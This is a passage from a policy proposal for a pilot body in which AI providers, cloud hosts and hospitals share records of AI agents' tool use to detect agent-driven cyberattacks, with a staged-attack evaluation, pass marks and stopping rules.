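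All four studies predate large-scale attacks by agents, and they cover addresses, websites and files. Such clues now matter less, because 79% of the attacks that one security company detected in 2025 involved no malware, according to figures that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite. Feeds that describe behaviour might overlap more or be even harder to compare, and the pilot would be one of the first chances to find out.

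### Designing the pilot

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest a small pilot with members from different industries to find technical, legal and competitive obstacles before a wider launch. Seven companies would be enough: two large model providers, a small one, a large cloud provider, a small host, a platform for AI software and a firm that runs agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed the Paris declaration and could fill four of these places. The small host will be the hardest to recruit and may need to be paid. A group of hospitals, a national response team and an ISAC would receive the alerts and report what they see.

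The pilot should use only one kind of signal, preferably records of agents' tool use. Each record would list the tools an agent called, in what order and how quickly, the machines it contacted and, if known, the version of the model it ran on. Members would leave out the user's name and the conversation. Tool use suits a pilot because organizations at each layer see a different part of it. The model provider sees the agent ask for a tool, the cloud host sees the program run, and the hospital sees the connection arrive. If analysts can't match these three views of one event, they are unlikely to succeed with vaguer signals.

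Even this record needs legal clearance, because EU law can treat an internet address as personal data.

There may be too few real attacks across several members in nine months to judge the pilot, so an outside evaluator should stage 40 against decoy systems that imitate hospitals. The members' senior lawyers would know about the exercise, but their security teams and the body's analysts would not. The evaluator should replay recordings of past agent activity instead of using live agents, because the Hugging Face breach began as a hacking test.

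Members would share their records with the analysts for 20 of the staged attacks, chosen at random. For the other 20, each company's security team would work alone. An attack counts as found if somebody warns the decoy's operator before the recording ends. Suppose 12 of 20 attacks are found with sharing and four of 20 without. If sharing made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. Researchers can rarely run such a controlled test of threat sharing, because withholding warnings about real attacks would be unethical.

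The governments should agree on the pass marks below before the first record arrives. Otherwise, everyone involved will be tempted to call any result a success.

| Measure | Pass | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks found with sharing, compared with those found without | At least 8 more out of 20 | No more than 2 extra |
| Relevant signals that are new to the recipient | At least 50% | Under 20% |
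| Time from the second piece of evidence to the alert | Half within 2 hours and 90% within 8 | Half take over 24 hours |
| Alerts that lead to action within a day | At least a third | Under a tenth |
| Matches lost without the largest contributor | No more than 50% | Over 80% |

These numbers are judgements, and the planners may have good reasons to change them before the pilot starts. Two hours gives a person time to check each alert. Amazon's decoy network updates the company's own defences within 30 minutes, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, but it doesn't have to combine evidence from rivals.

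"Relevant" and "action" both need strict definitions. The recipient should judge whether a signal is relevant, and should automatically compare the signal with its own records so that it can't claim afterwards to have known already. Action means that the recipient blocked something, closed an account, fixed a weakness or searched its systems because of the signal. An auditor should check a sample of reported actions, since a friendly member might report action it didn't take.

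The last measure has to be read knowing that every match needs evidence from at least two members. If all seven companies contributed equally and each match involved two of them, each company would take part in two-sevenths of the matches, or about 29%. A limit of 50% allows for large companies seeing more. If the figure is over 80%, the body mostly depends on one company's detection work and would collapse if that company left.

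The pilot should also measure how much time members spend handling alerts. In interviews for Bouwman's 2020 study, security professionals seemed to care more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every threat. If a hospital has to sort through false alerts for two days to find each useful one, it will stop reading the alerts, even if they contain new information.

### When to stop

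Some failures are reasons to give up, but others only call for a change in design. Slow alerts can usually be fixed with more staff or fewer handoffs between offices. If few recipients act, the alerts may be badly written, or the hospitals may need help using them. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked shared incident-response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness and information-sharing systems sixth, so a clear playbook may be the cheapest fix. The pilot could make one such change and continue for three more months.

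Four results should stop the project:

1. **Sharing doesn't help to find the staged attacks.** If it finds no more than two extra out of 20, the analysts can't yet do the job that justifies the body. Funders should pay for research on tracing agents and try again when the methods improve.
2. **The necessary companies won't join.** If the pilot has fewer than two large model providers or no cloud provider after three months, more planning is unlikely to persuade them. Governments would then have to consider legal duties to share.
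3. **Almost everything depends on one contributor.** That company could offer warnings by itself at much lower cost.
4. **The body can't keep secrets.** A successful break-in to its systems doesn't always mean it was careless, but a leak that ordinary precautions would have prevented should end the pilot.

The project would also end if SAFE agreed, during the six months of planning, to add a fast channel and a team of analysts. This fifth result would be a good one, and the founder should then give SAFE the pilot's members, software and money.

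The commissioning agreement should end the project in March 2028 unless the governments publicly decide to continue it after seeing the auditor's results. If the project ends, members' records should be deleted within 30 days, and the evaluator should publish the results, including the failures, so that anyone founding a similar body doesn't have to spend another $6 million to learn the same thing.
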